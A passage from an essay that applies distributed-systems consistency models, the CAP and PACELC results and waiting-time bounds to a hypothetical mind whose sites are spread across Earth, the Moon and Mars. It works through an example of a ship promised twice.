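- Mars: reads *trip* → cancelled, then reads *log* → sound

The crack led to the cancellation, so causal consistency requires the Mars site to find the crack once it has seen the cancellation. Eventual consistency allows the history as long as the Mars site finds the crack at some point. The cancellation could easily reach Mars first if the Moon's message were lost and had to be sent again, while Earth's got through.

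A site in such a mind could have conclusions without the reasons for them, and its memory of the past could change. Almeida (2024), in *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems*, describes systems that in effect re-execute earlier operations, so that the past may be "rewritten". An outsider who found two sites in disagreement could conclude only that they had not yet reached agreement.

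### Four guarantees for a train of thought

Terry and colleagues also described four weaker guarantees that apply to a session. A session is a series of related operations, such as one customer's visit to a website. In a mind, it could be a train of thought. The requirements below follow Viotti and Vukolić.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What memory could be like without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | A read reflects every earlier write in the session | The mind promises the ship, checks its promises and finds none |
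| Monotonic reads | A read never returns an older value than an earlier read did | After learning of the crack, the mind again believes the hull is sound |
| Monotonic writes | Every site applies the session's writes in the order the session made them | The mind makes a promise and withdraws it, but one site applies the withdrawal first and still remembers the promise as binding |
| Writes follow reads | Every site places a write after the writes that the session had already read | A site remembers the cancellation but not the crack that led to it |

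A thought that stays at one site gets some of this automatically. Landers and Kramer point out that an observer always sees its own writes at once, so read your writes is a real guarantee only when there is a second observer. They count even a reconnected customer as a second observer. The corresponding case in a mind is a thought that begins on Earth and continues on Mars. If the Mars replicas are behind, the thought will continue without its own recent decisions. The message that carries it to Mars could also carry everything it has read and written, which would preserve read your writes and monotonic reads.

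Almeida considers two of the four guarantees, monotonic reads and read your writes, more fundamental than the others. He builds general versions of them into his framework as monotonic visibility and local visibility. This makes sense for a mind, because without them a train of thought can lose track of what it has already read or written, whereas the other two concern how its results appear elsewhere. Causal consistency includes all four, and the history of the cancelled trip violates only one of them, writes follow reads.

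### Why beliefs that pass separately can fail together

Linearizability can be checked one belief at a time, which is convenient because a mind has a great many beliefs. Herlihy and Wing proved that a history is linearizable if and only if the operations on each item, taken alone, are linearizable. To see why, we can choose an instant for each operation to take effect, working one item at a time, and then put all the instants on one timeline. Each instant still lies between the start and end of its operation, and each item still behaves as it did alone.

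Sequential consistency has no common clock to hold the items together. In the double claim, each entry passes alone and only the combination fails.

Herlihy and Wing's example uses two queues, which could be waiting lists for the ship and for its dock. Earth adds Ito to the ship list and then to the dock list. Mars adds Okafor to the dock list and then to the ship list. Earth then takes the first name from the ship list and gets Okafor, while Mars takes the first name from the dock list and gets Ito. Either result is possible alone. But for Okafor to be first on the ship list, Mars must have finished both its entries before Earth made its first, so Okafor would be first on the dock list too.

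Causal consistency also fails to carry over from the parts to the whole. In the history of the cancelled trip, the log and the trip are each causally consistent when checked alone, but the whole history is not. Eventual agreement does carry over, because if every item settles, everything has settled. Checking item by item works for the first and last of the four levels but not for the two between them. An examiner could confirm that every belief in a mind was sequentially consistent and still miss that no single order explained the mind as a whole.

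Even a linearizable mind can promise the ship twice. Suppose Earth and Mars each check the list of promises, find it empty, and then promise the ship. Linearizability allows this because a single copy could have handled both reads before both writes. If each site writes its claim before checking, at least one will find the other's claim. Herlihy and Wing accept this limitation of linearizability and recommend serializability for invariants that span several items. Serializability makes whole transactions appear to run one at a time.

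### Whether the levels form one scale

Every linearizable history is sequentially consistent, and every sequentially consistent history is causally consistent. The next step down fails, as another history shows:

- Earth: writes *borrower* = Ito, then reads *borrower* → Okafor from then on
- Mars: writes *borrower* = Okafor, then reads *borrower* → Ito from then on
- Moon: reads *borrower* → Ito, then reads *borrower* → Okafor from then on

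Neither write led to the other, so under causal memory, Earth and Mars can each permanently treat the other's write as the later one. Almeida notes that replicas under causal memory can diverge forever, which eventual consistency forbids. In *Causal Consistency*, Perrin, Mostefaoui and Jard (2016) therefore place the weak models on two branches, with causal memory on one and eventual consistency on the other.

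"Causal consistency" has several meanings, and Bouajjani, Enea and colleagues (2016) distinguish three in *On Verifying Causal Consistency*. In the weakest, sites may order unrelated updates differently and later revise that order. Under causal memory, a site cannot revise its order, but its order may differ from those of other sites. Causal convergence requires all sites to put unrelated updates in the same order. Neither causal memory nor causal convergence is stronger than the other.

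Viotti and Vukolić seem to have mixed the two. Their prose allows sites to see unrelated updates in different orders, but their formula uses one total order to settle all conflicts. For simple stored values, this already means that any two sites that have seen the same writes will read the same value. They then add that same requirement to define a stronger model.

For a mind, causal memory and causal convergence offer different kinds of continuity. Under causal memory, each site has a stable history that makes sense in the order in which the site received the updates, but the sites may never share a single history. Under causal convergence they do share one, but a site may have to place an update that arrived late before one it already had. With causal convergence as the third level, the four levels do form a chain, from linearizability through sequential consistency and causal convergence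 to eventual consistency.

### Two settings in place of one scale

Landers and Kramer explain why a single scale keeps breaking down. They describe each model mainly by two settings. One, which they call closure, is how much of an update's history a site must have seen before it sees the update: nothing, earlier updates to the same item, earlier updates in the same session, or everything that led to it. The other is how widely the system puts concurrent updates into a single order: not at all, separately for each item, or across all items. These are some of the models they place in this way:

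| Model | History a site must have seen | Order for concurrent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual | None | None |
| Per-item sequential | Updates to the same item | One order for each item |
| Causal | Everything that led to the update | None |
| Causal+ | Everything that led to the update | One order for each item |
| Sequential | Everything that led to the update | One order for everything |

The table ranks causal consistency above eventual consistency, which appears to contradict Perrin and colleagues. But eventual consistency in this table guarantees only that updates arrive, not that sites that have received the same conflicting updates will agree on a value. Whether they do depends, in Landers and Kramer's scheme, on a separate rule for turning a site's updates into an answer.

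The settings are not fully independent. If all sites follow one order for everything, and that order never puts an effect before its cause, a site that has reached an update must already have seen everything that led to it, so the first setting makes no difference. For similar reasons, the twelve combinations of settings reduce to eight distinct levels. But if the order could put an effect before its cause in even one run, for instance because the system sorts updates by unreliable clocks, all twelve are distinct.

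Linearizability has no row because, Landers and Kramer argue, no choice of settings can produce it. The settings concern only the messages a site has seen. Suppose the Moon site writes "unfit" at noon, and the Mars site reads "fit" at 12:10. Linearizability forbids this result if the write ended at noon, but allows it if the write was still in progress at 12:10. The Mars site has received the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Landers and Kramer conclude that linearizability takes two systems, a store for the data and a serializer that puts operations in an order that respects real time. The serializer could be a lock, a single site that assigns places in the order, a round of voting, or accurate clocks combined with waiting.

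The argument about timing is sound, but Landers and Kramer go too far when they also claim that the serializer must be global and that the order must come from "a distinguished point". Linearizable items stay linearizable when combined, so each item can have its own serializer, which Herlihy and Wing count as an advantage of the model. The ABD algorithms don't need a special site even for one item, since any site can complete a read or write by contacting a majority of sites. A linearizable mind therefore doesn't need a central site, but its sites do have to wait for replies or for a clock before they finish an operation, and the length of the wait depends on the distance between them.

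### Degrees in a partial order

Suppose one mind is causally consistent, and another keeps a single order for the changes to each item. Every site of the causal mind that knows about the cancelled trip also knows about the crack, but its sites may disagree about whether Ito or Okafor was given the ship last. The other mind's sites agree on the order of borrowers, but one of them may know about the cancellation and not the crack. Neither mind is more unified than the other. Ranking them would require deciding whether shared reasons matter more than a shared record of each item, which the consistency models don't determine.

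A mind's degree of unity can still be defined as the strongest model that all its histories satisfy, provided that combinations of models count as models. A mind may satisfy two incomparable models at once. Since a model is a set of legal histories, the histories that belong to both sets also form a model, which is stronger than either, so there is always a strongest one. The mind's degree of unity is then a position in a partial order rather than a score.

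We can still rank two minds if one satisfies every consistency model that the other does and at least one more. On the chain that runs through causal convergence, we can rank any two minds this way, but the ranking doesn't measure how far apart they are. Going from linearizability to sequential consistency makes no difference that a site could notice by itself, while going from sequential consistency to causal convergence allows the mind to claim the same ship twice. We can therefore say that one mind is more unified than another, but not that it is twice as unified, or that two minds differ as much as two others.

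A mind's level of agreement may also be hard to establish. Bouajjani and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single record is causally consistent is NP-complete, so known general methods can take exponentially long as records grow. The check is fast if each write carries a unique value. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether all its possible runs are causally consistent, even if the systems have only two sites and a finite number of states. In the same setting, algorithms exist for linearizability and eventual consistency, so causal consistency, which lies between them, is harder to verify than either.

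## What close agreement costs in waiting time and availability

In the ship example, the Mars site could have avoided its bad promise by waiting ten more minutes for the news of the crack, but it couldn't have known that any news was coming. To keep its sites in close agreement, a mind has to make them wait routinely, even when no news is coming. Computer scientists have proved how long the waits must be under the stronger consistency models, and what a system has to give up when messages don't arrive at all.

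### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Two years later, Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved what people now call the CAP theorem, after the three initials. They used these definitions:

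- Consistency is linearizability.
- Availability means that every request to a working site gets a response, with no limit on how long the response may take.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between sites.

The theorem concerns a single stored item that sites can read and write. If messages may be lost, no system can guarantee that operations on the item are both linearizable and available. For the proof, suppose that the ship's condition starts as "fit" and that no messages get through between Earth and Mars.

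1. Earth writes "unfit". Availability requires the write to finish, although Earth hears nothing from Mars.
2. Consider a separate run in which nobody writes anything and Mars reads the ship's condition. Availability requires an answer, and the only correct one is "fit".
3. Now let Mars read after Earth's write has finished. The Mars site has received nothing, so it is in the same state as in the run without the write, and it answers "fit" again.
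4. This read began after the write ended but returned the old value, which linearizability forbids.

Gilbert and Lynch extended the proof to sites that can measure how much time has passed, because a site on Mars can't use a timer to learn what the site on Earth wrote. A system can have any two of the three properties, sometimes trivially. A mind that ignored every request would never contradict itself, with or without a partition, and one that always answered with its original beliefs would always be available.

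### Lost messages and late ones

Kleppmann (2015) argues in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* that partition tolerance is an assumption that partitions may occur, so it is misleading to summarize CAP as a choice of two properties out of three, as people often do. For example, the designers of a mind spread across Earth and Mars can't prevent the Sun from coming between the planets, so they can only choose between consistency and availability while it blocks communication.

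In 2012 Brewer revised his account, explaining that all three properties are "more continuous than binary", according to the survey *NoSQL Databases* (2020). Kleppmann replies that the theorem's properties either hold or don't, so Brewer's version is a rule of thumb that nobody could prove or disprove.

Kleppmann also finds the definition of availability both too strict and too loose. It requires a site to answer even when it is completely cut off, a test that many systems with excellent records of staying in service would fail. Yet it allows the answer to take any finite time, so if every partition eventually ends, a linearizable system can wait for the end and still count as available. The Sun disrupts the link to Mars for about 12 to 20 days. A mind that stopped and waited would be available by this definition, but not in practice to a settlement that needed the ship that week.

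The theorem therefore needs partitions that last forever. But then even eventual consistency is impossible, because updates never cross the partition. To separate the two models, Kleppmann considers only runs in which every message eventually arrives, with no limit on the delay. A system that always answers can be eventually consistent in all such runs, but not linearizable in all of them. He calls this the key result of CAP and "arguably not a very interesting" one. It seems to me more interesting than the original for a mind on several planets, because it deals with late messages instead of lost ones, and messages between planets are always late.

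Kleppmann prefers to measure availability as the share of requests that a system answers within a time limit, and to treat a partition as a long delay. On this view, a message that arrives after the deadline for acting has the same effect as a lost one. If the settlement on Mars needs an answer within five minutes and Earth is 20 light-minutes away, the settlement is cut off from Earth for that decision, even though the link is working. If the decision is due in two months, even a 20-day blackout doesn't cut the settlement off.

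Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, had already argued that consistency requires a trade-off even when nothing has failed. His formula, PACELC, combines the two choices: if there is a partition (P), a system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L), the time an operation takes, against consistency (C). *NoSQL Databases* reports that PACELC has since been formally proved. Partitions are rare in a well-run data centre, so the second choice matters more often there. In a mind with a site on Mars, the two choices are almost the same, because either way the site must decide whether to wait for distant news.

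### The shortest possible waits

Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, proposed a computer memory that gained speed by allowing inconsistent states. (This is Jonathan Sandberg, not the Anders Sandberg who wrote about planet-sized computers.) They also found a limit on how fast a sequentially consistent memory can be, which Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, later made precise. If d is the longest time a message can take between any two sites, then

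longest read + longest write ≥ d.

The double claim to the ship shows why. If a write and a read together took less than d, Earth and Mars could each write a claim and check for the other's before any message arrived. Neither would see the other's claim, which sequential consistency forbids.

For a mind that thinks in cycles of 10 milliseconds, the limit works out as follows.

| Farthest site | Least total for a read and a write | In thinking cycles |
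|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.27 s | 127 |
| Mars, closest | 180 s | 18,000 |
| Mars, farthest | 1,320 s | 132,000 |

The mind can choose which kind of operation has to wait. Attiya and Welch describe one method in which reads are instantaneous and writes take up to 2d, and another that does the reverse. Both deliver all updates to every site in the same order. With instantaneous reads, a site may act on its own replica at any time, but a change of belief isn't complete until the update has taken its place in the common order. This would suit beliefs that the mind consults constantly and seldom changes. *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency (Extended Version)* (2016) shows that waiting in only one kind of operation is still enough when sites may crash and messages may take any length of time.

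A mind need not be idle throughout a wait of 132,000 cycles. Attiya and Welch assume that each site has at most one unfinished operation, but a mind could pursue other thoughts, as people do while they wait for a letter, and the limit would then apply only to the thought that needs the answer.

### Long but predictable delays

Linearizability also imposes a minimum waiting time that depends on how uncertain the message delays are. Suppose every message takes between d − u and d, and the sites' clocks run at the right speed but haven't been set to the same time. Attiya and Welch proved that the longest read must take at least u/4 and the longest write at least u/2. Kleppmann reports that Mavronicolas and Roth later raised the minimum for reads to u/2.

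The limit on reads follows from a case in which Earth and Mars take turns reading the ship's condition while the Moon site changes it to "unfit". At some point, one of them reads "fit" and the other reads "unfit" immediately afterwards. Suppose Earth is the one that reads "fit". If the message delays are uncertain enough, everything on Mars could have happened u/2 earlier, with the same messages arriving in the same order at every site. Mars would then have read "unfit" before Earth read "fit", which linearizability forbids if the reads don't overlap. No site could detect the difference, so reads must last long enough to overlap.

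The delay between planets is long but predictable, because sites that know the orbits can calculate how it changes. Attiya and Welch's minimum times for linearizable reads and writes depend on the uncertainty in the delay, and would be zero if the delay were perfectly predictable. If congestion at a relay made the arrival time uncertain by two seconds, reads would have to take at least half a second and writes at least one second, which is still small next to a delay of 20 minutes.

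The limit of d still applies, because linearizability is stronger than sequential consistency and so can't be faster. Attiya and Welch show that when delays are known and constant, it is no slower either. In one of their methods, reads take no time, and a site that writes a new value sends it to all the others and waits for a time d before changing its own replica. Every other site makes the change at the same moment, holding the message until then if it arrives early.

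In the ship example, the Moon site finds the crack at noon and sends out "unfit". Earth receives the message after 1.27 seconds, but under this method it doesn't apply it until 12:20, when all three sites switch from "fit" to "unfit" together. The mind is linearizable throughout, but the Mars site can still promise the ship at 12:10, because the write is in progress until 12:20 and a read during that time may return "fit". The Moon site also has to treat the ship as fit for those twenty minutes, even though it can see the crack in the hull. If it acts on what it sees, it is using information that the linearizable replicas don't yet contain.

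Under the opposite method, writes are instantaneous and reads take time d. The Mars site would begin its read at 12:10 and get the answer "unfit" at 12:30, in time to refuse the request. But every site has to wait 20 minutes to consult any shared belief, including one it has just formed.

Kleppmann says that under linearizability both reads and writes take time proportional to the network delay, while under sequential consistency only one of them must. This summary is reasonable for the internet, where congestion and lost messages can make u almost as large as d. It is too pessimistic for a mind with good clocks and predictable links, which can have instantaneous reads even under linearizability.

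Those reads depend on no message taking longer than d to arrive. If a message gets lost and the sender repeats it only after 40 minutes without a reply, the repeat arrives an hour after the first attempt. A mind that had set d to 20 minutes would break linearizability, and its sites might not notice at the time. To allow for one such loss, it would have to set d to an hour. It could instead send several copies of every message in quick succession, which would protect against brief interference but not against longer disruption from the Sun.

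### What linearizability requires without clocks

If the sites can't rely on clocks or a maximum delay, they can determine the order of distant events only from chains of messages. Nataf and Moses (2024) proved how many of these chains a linearizable item needs.

In a linearizable system, readers need to hear from writers, and writers also need to hear from earlier readers. Suppose Earth reads "fit", the Moon site then writes "unfit", and Mars later reads "unfit". Before the Moon's write can finish, a chain of messages that started after Earth's read began must reach the Moon from Earth. Otherwise, different delays could have put Earth's read after the write without changing what any site experienced. Earth would then have read "fit" after the ship's condition had become "unfit". As Nataf and Moses point out, much of the communication in such a system therefore serves only to establish timing.

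If up to f sites may crash, every operation must include a round trip to at least f other sites before it finishes. A mind with sites on Earth, the Moon and Mars that can survive the loss of one site therefore needs a round trip to at least one other site for each operation. The round trip between Earth and the Moon takes 2.54 seconds. A round trip from Mars takes between 6 and 44 minutes, and is required even to read a belief that nobody has changed in years. If a blackout cut Mars off, Earth and the Moon could continue as a majority, but the Mars site could neither read nor change any linearizable belief.

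This is compatible with instantaneous reads in a mind with good clocks, because Nataf and Moses assume that messages may take any length of time and that sites cannot access real time. Relying on clocks is faster, but a late message can lead to a wrong answer. Message chains avoid that error but can take arbitrarily long.

### The argument from size to weak consistency

In the blog post *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones, who writes about the design of artificial minds, applies CAP and PACELC to a mind made up of a swarm. Such a mind could "splinter" and still act rapidly, scijones suggests, if it later repaired its knowledge so that all its parts agreed on some sequence of events. For scijones, eventual consistency is the least that would let the swarm count as one mind, and anything stronger is optional. A more ambitious argument holds that a very large agent has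 no choice but to accept weak consistency:

1. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay between an agent's farthest parts grows with its size.
2. Under sequential consistency or any stronger model, the longest read and the longest write together take at least as long as that delay.
3. An agent must sometimes consult shared items and change them within a deadline set by its surroundings.
4. Those deadlines don't get longer as the agent gets larger.
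5. Beyond some size, the agent must therefore either miss deadlines or keep some shared items under a model weaker than sequential consistency.

The premises about light and about reads and writes are secure, and together they imply that a time limit on reading and writing also limits how far apart a mind's sites can be. If a mind must read and write a shared item within one second in total, its sites can be at most 300,000 km apart, which rules out having one on Earth and another on the Moon. If the total must fit within a single cycle of 10 milliseconds, the maximum is 3,000 km. Anders Sandberg's one-way formula gives the same figure for the maximum diameter of a spherical mind with cycles of that length.

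The premise about deadlines is less secure, since it depends on what the agent does. The settlement on Mars might be content to wait an hour for an answer about a ship it wants in the spring, but not for one about a meteorite that is about to hit its greenhouse. An agent can also reply "ask me again in forty minutes", as people do when they need to consult a colleague, and remain linearizable. Missing a deadline can do harm, but it does not make the agent's answers contradictory.

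The conclusion also applies only to items that distant sites share and that the mind must both read and write quickly. If a belief changes slowly, sites can read it instantly and wait only when they write. Guarantees weaker than sequential consistency can still be strong, and one of these, a form of causal consistency, requires no waiting. The argument therefore shows that a large agent in a fast-moving environment can't behave like a single copy in every respect, but not that its parts can agree only eventually.

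### Thinking more slowly

The argument might not apply to a large mind that slowed down. If each thinking cycle lasted 2.2 minutes instead of 10 milliseconds, a delay of 22 minutes would last only ten cycles, the top of the range that Sandberg gives for the human brain. By that measure, the mind would be about as well synchronized as we are, but it would take 3 hours and 40 minutes to do what it now does in a second.

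Thinking more slowly reduces the wait in cycles but not in minutes, so it helps only when deadlines are generous. A mind that did mathematics, with no one waiting for its results, could work this way, but for a mind that lends out ships, slower thinking would only add to the delay.

### Keeping the deciding parts together

A mind could make all its decisions on Earth and use its other sites only to sense and act. Gilbert and Lynch describe this arrangement for data. One designated site holds the item, and the others forward every request to it and wait for the reply. Agreement on Earth would be fast, but when Mars is 20 light-minutes away, a request from there would take 40 minutes to get a reply. The mind would avoid weak consistency, but the parts of it that think would have to stay within a small region.

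A better arrangement keeps each item at the site that uses it most. The Moon site could keep the list of promises for the ship, which is docked there, and the Mars site could run its own greenhouse. Each site would decide at once about the items it keeps and wait only when it needed an item kept elsewhere. Linearizable items remain linearizable when combined, so the whole mind could be linearizable even though it made most of its decisions locally. The limit on reads and writes still holds, but it concerns the slowest operations, which here are those on items kept at another site. The settlement would still wait 40 minutes to hear about the ship. A decision that involved several items, such as lending the ship and reserving a dock on Mars for it, would need further coordination.

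Kleppmann describes existing systems that compromise by providing linearizability within each data centre and causal consistency between data centres. A mind spread across planets could likewise have closely unified thought on each planet and looser agreement between planets. This resembles Sandberg's hierarchy of synchronized subsystems, with an exact level of agreement specified at each stage. But the argument's conclusion still holds for everything the planets share.

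### Waiting only for some operations

In *Event Horizon*, Arns, Ng and colleagues (2026) try to use coordination only where it is necessary. Earlier systems already divided operations into strong ones, which wait for agreement, and weak ones, which don't. Arns and colleagues argue that those systems coordinate too much because they treat every conflict as mutual, as if each operation had to take account of the other. In an auction, the decision to close must be based on a definite set of bids, or different sites could announce different winners. But the system can record a bid without checking whether someone is closing the auction at that moment, because it can reject the bid afterwards.

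In the paper's model, semi-linearizability, all sites carry out the strong operations in one order that respects real time. Between two strong operations is a "bag" of weak ones, which sites can apply in different orders because the order doesn't affect the result. A site performs a weak operation immediately and answers the user. Each strong operation carries a vector clock that shows which weak operations come before it. If a site has already performed other weak operations, it moves them after the strong one. The event horizon of the title is the point at which a strong operation fixes the order of what came before it.

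Arns and colleagues tested a system of this kind, called DeMon, in five regions from Finland to Singapore, with average round trips of 74 to 388 milliseconds. On a standard auction benchmark, over 75 percent of operations took less than a millisecond. Strong operations took a median of 245 milliseconds, the same as in the fully linearizable system used for comparison. In a separate test with counters that must never fall below zero, DeMon's average time rose in proportion to the share of strong operations. Earlier mixed systems became slower than the fully linearizable one by the time half the operations were strong.

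If one operation in a thousand needed a 40-minute round trip to Mars and the rest were instantaneous, the average wait would be 2.4 seconds. That average is misleading because the one operation would still take 40 minutes, and it might be the only one that mattered.

Suppose the mind auctions the use of its ship. Earth has a bid of 100 and the Moon site a bid of 200, and both sites have received both bids. Mars then accepts a bid of 300, but the Moon site closes the auction before that bid reaches it. The vector clock attached to the closing includes the first two bids and nothing from Mars, so the ship goes to the bidder who offered 200. When the bid from Mars arrives, every site places it after the closing, so it is invalid. In DeMon's test, this happened only to bids made within a fraction of a second of the closing. With Mars 20 light-minutes away, it would happen to every bid accepted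 there in the last 20 minutes before the closing, unless the mind announced an earlier deadline for bidders on Mars.

Arns and colleagues acknowledge that users may be surprised when the system revokes their bids, and recommend showing which results are still provisional. They also note that if revoking a bid were unacceptable, there would be no one-sided dependency to exploit, and bids would have to wait too. For the mind, this means that its quick answers would be provisional instead of binding. At 12:10 the Mars site could tell the settlement that it had recorded the request, and about 40 minutes later it could confirm whether the settlement had the ship. This wouldn't help a settlement that needed a binding answer at 12:10.

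## Causal consistency and the limit of what can be promised without waiting

A mind that has to answer the settlement on Mars at 12:10 can use only the information already at the Mars site. Engineers commonly say that the strongest guarantee it can still keep is causal consistency, under which no site receives an effect without its causes. Maxwell Clarke repeats this claim in a comment on *Against Time in Agent Models* and proposes designing minds around causal consistency. The claim is nearly right, but the theorems behind it concern slightly different consistency models and depend on conditions that a mind on several planets might not meet.

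### Holding back an update until its causes arrive

Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues (2011), in *Don’t Settle for Eventual*, describe a data store called COPS that never makes its users wait for a distant data centre. Every data centre has a full copy of the data. Each copy is linearizable internally, because delays within one data centre are tiny, and updates travel between data centres in the background. If the mind's three sites worked like this, the case of the cancelled trip would go as follows:

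1. At noon the Moon site finds the crack and records it as version 1 of the inspection log.
2. Earth reads the log. The system keeps a list, called the context, of what a train of operations has read and written, and adds version 1 of the log to it.
3. At 12:01 Earth writes that the trip is cancelled, which takes effect on Earth at once. The system attaches the context to this write as its dependencies. It then replaces the context with the write itself, since anything that depends on the cancellation also depends on the crack.
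4. The cancellation reaches Mars at 12:21. If the Mars site already has version 1 of the log, it makes the cancellation visible. Otherwise it holds the cancellation back until the log entry arrives.

Reads on Mars return whatever is visible there and never wait. The site has to check only the nearest dependencies, because it already applied the same rule to the earlier ones. In Lloyd and colleagues' tests, the median read took 0.37 milliseconds and the median write took 0.57. Their "data centres" were parts of a single cluster, so these figures reflect the time spent on bookkeeping without the delay of communicating over long distances.

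Causal consistency can delay updates when messages arrive out of order. Suppose the Moon's report to Mars gets lost, and the Moon site resends it at 12:40 after receiving no acknowledgement. The report arrives at 1 p.m. The cancellation, which reached Mars at 12:21, has to wait in a queue for those 39 minutes, while the Mars site goes on believing that the trip is planned and the hull is sound. Any later messages from Earth that depend on the cancellation have to wait too. Under eventual consistency, the Mars site would have learned of the cancellation at 12:21, though not the reason for it. Causal consistency can therefore leave a site's beliefs out of date in order to keep them coherent, which is a bad tradeoff if the news is urgent.

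One remedy is to send the reasons along with the conclusion. Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin, in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence*, describe a design in which each site regularly sends the others its whole log, including updates it received from elsewhere. Earth's message would then contain the Moon's report, and Mars would have both at 12:21. The system in Spirovska, Didona and Zwaenepoel's *Optimistic Causal Consistency for Geo-Replicated Key-Value Stores* (2017) instead makes updates visible immediately and checks dependencies only when somebody asks for data. Mars could read the cancellation at 12:21, but if it then consulted the log, it would have to wait until 1 p.m. for an answer.

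### Reading several beliefs together

A decision usually rests on several beliefs, and a site that reads them one after another can mix old and new ones. In an example from Lloyd and colleagues, Alice restricts her photo album to friends and then adds photos. Eve's request reads the old permission, which lets anyone in, and then reads the new contents. Similarly, the Mars site might read that the hull is sound, receive both updates, and then read that the trip is cancelled. Each read is causally consistent, but the site believes that the mind cancelled a trip on a sound ship.

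An extended version of the store, COPS-GT, lets a user read a group of items together. Each value comes with a full list of its dependencies. If the first round of reads returns an older version of an item than another value depends on, the system fetches the newer version in a second round. That version is always stored locally by then, so the user doesn't wait for another data centre. A mind would need a similar mechanism whenever it formed an intention from more than one belief.

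The full lists can become very long. Each dependency takes up about 12 bytes, and the system can drop it only after confirming that every data centre has the update it refers to. In an example from Lloyd and colleagues, a user makes 100 writes a second and confirmation takes six seconds, so each write carries 600 dependencies. A train of thought with one write in every 10-millisecond step would also make 100 writes a second, but confirmation from Mars would take 40 minutes. Each write would then carry 240,000 dependencies, or 2.9 megabytes. By the end of a 20-day blackout, each write would carry about 2 gigabytes. The simpler version of COPS avoids this by sending only the nearest dependencies.

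### The theorem on real-time causal consistency

Mahajan and colleagues proved that real-time causal consistency, which is slightly stronger than causal consistency, is the limit of what can be promised without waiting. It adds the requirement that if one operation ended before another began, the later one cannot come first in the order that explains what the sites read. In their version, a read returns every write that no other write has replaced. A read at a site that has received both promises of the ship would therefore return two borrowers, Ito and Okafor, and a separate procedure would have to choose between them.

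The theorem has these conditions:

- Messages may take any finite time, arrive in any order or disappear. Sites have no access to real time, and their own clocks may run at different speeds.
- Reading an item does not change what the system stores, and the system orders operations without regard to the values written.
- Every read and write finishes, whichever messages get lost.
- The system is one-way convergent. If one site sends its updates to another, and the second then sends its updates back, both will read the same values without help from a third site.

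Under these conditions, no system can guarantee anything stronger than real-time causal consistency, and the design that exchanges logs does guarantee it.

The last condition excludes some systems that are strict but useless. If sites never communicated and each always returned its own latest write, the system would always be available and would technically be stronger than causal consistency.

To see why nothing stronger works, suppose a system rules out some history that real-time causal consistency allows. An adversary who controls the network can try to force that history by delivering messages only where one operation in the history led to another. Availability still requires every operation to finish, and convergence requires the delivered messages to carry the updates. Each site therefore ends up with exactly the information it has in the forbidden history.

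The system's only remaining option is to treat one of two concurrent writes as having replaced the other. Suppose it returns only Okafor, as if the promise on Mars had replaced the one on Earth. That fits the order in time if Earth made its promise at 11:55 and Mars at 12:10. But if Mars had made its promise at 11:50, no message could have crossed before 11:55, so the same events would have occurred at each site. The system would again return only Okafor, letting an earlier promise replace a later one, which the real-time requirement forbids. The system must therefore return both names, as in the history it was supposed to rule out.

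The same case shows that a system can promise more than plain causal consistency without making anybody wait. A system that always favours the site with the highest rank is causally consistent, but it sometimes lets an earlier write replace a later one. Real-time causal consistency forbids this and also requires no waiting.

A mind with good clocks falls outside the theorem, because its sites could use timestamps to work out which promise came first. The limit on reads and writes that Attiya and Welch proved still applies, so such a mind can't have sequential consistency without waiting. Mahajan and colleagues' proof doesn't settle whether it could have something stronger than causal consistency but weaker than sequential consistency. They also found that models stronger than causal consistency are possible if two sites have to agree only when messages can travel both ways between them, though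 the ones they found were all artificial. In that case, the sites could settle on an order for concurrent updates while exchanging them.

### The theorem on observable causal consistency

Attiya, Ellen and Morrison (2015), in *Limitations of highly-available eventually-consistent data stores*, proved a similar result for observable causal consistency. They considered eventually consistent stores that respond immediately and hold multi-valued registers, which can return several concurrent writes at once. Under some further assumptions about how the store works, no such store can satisfy a model strictly stronger than observable causal consistency.

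This model requires a store to show that two writes were concurrent if users could infer this from what they observed. Suppose Earth and Mars each make a log entry before promising the ship, and each then looks for the other's entry and finds none. If Earth's promise had led to Mars's, causal consistency would have required the Mars site to have Earth's log entry. The same holds in the other direction. Anyone who knows what both sites found can therefore infer that the promises were concurrent, so the store must return both promises.

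The theorem gives only an upper limit. Girault, Gössler and colleagues (2017), in *Monotonic Prefix Consistency in Distributed Systems*, called it an open question whether any store can provide observable causal consistency.

Attiya and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, a store that is both causally and eventually consistent must sometimes send messages of unbounded size. With n replicas and s items, there is for every k > 1 a run in which some message has a size of the order of

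min(n, s) × k bits.

This problem is less serious than it sounds for a mind with three sites. If each site had one event every 10 milliseconds, 64-bit counters in its vector clocks would take almost six billion years to overflow.

### Three ways to answer at once

*Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (2025) proves a theorem that supports the common statement for a broad class of models. Sites can answer immediately under a model if and only if, roughly, its rules about which updates a site must have seen don't meaningfully depend on a single order for all updates. Every model that meets this condition is at most as strong as causal consistency.

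Girault and colleagues study monotonic prefix consistency, which does not require a site to see its own updates. All sites apply updates in the same order, though some may be further along than others. This model is neither stronger nor weaker than causal consistency, and they proved that no available and convergent system can provide anything stronger than it either. Their proof treats updates and queries as separate operations and assumes that users can't tell where or when an update originated. Such users could not distinguish a system with monotonic prefix consistency from one with a single copy.

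In the simplest version, one site decides the order and the others forward their updates to it. If Earth had this role, the Mars site could answer every query immediately and would never disagree with Earth about the order of events. But the promise it made at 12:10 would reach Earth at 12:30 and appear in the Mars site's own records only at 12:50. The mind would have the same life story at every site, but the Mars site would be unable to remember what it had done in the past 40 minutes.

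Almeida proved a theorem that connects these cases. If operations never wait, practically no kind of stored data can have all four of the properties he calls closed past, local visibility, arbitration and monotonic visibility. Monotonic visibility means that once an update is visible at a site, it stays visible there. A mind that keeps this property must give up one of the other three, a choice Almeida calls a trilemma.

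| Property given up | What the property requires | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | All sites settle conflicts by one order | Earth and Mars disagree forever about who last borrowed the ship |
| Local visibility | A site sees its own earlier operations | The Mars site can't find its own promise until 12:50 |
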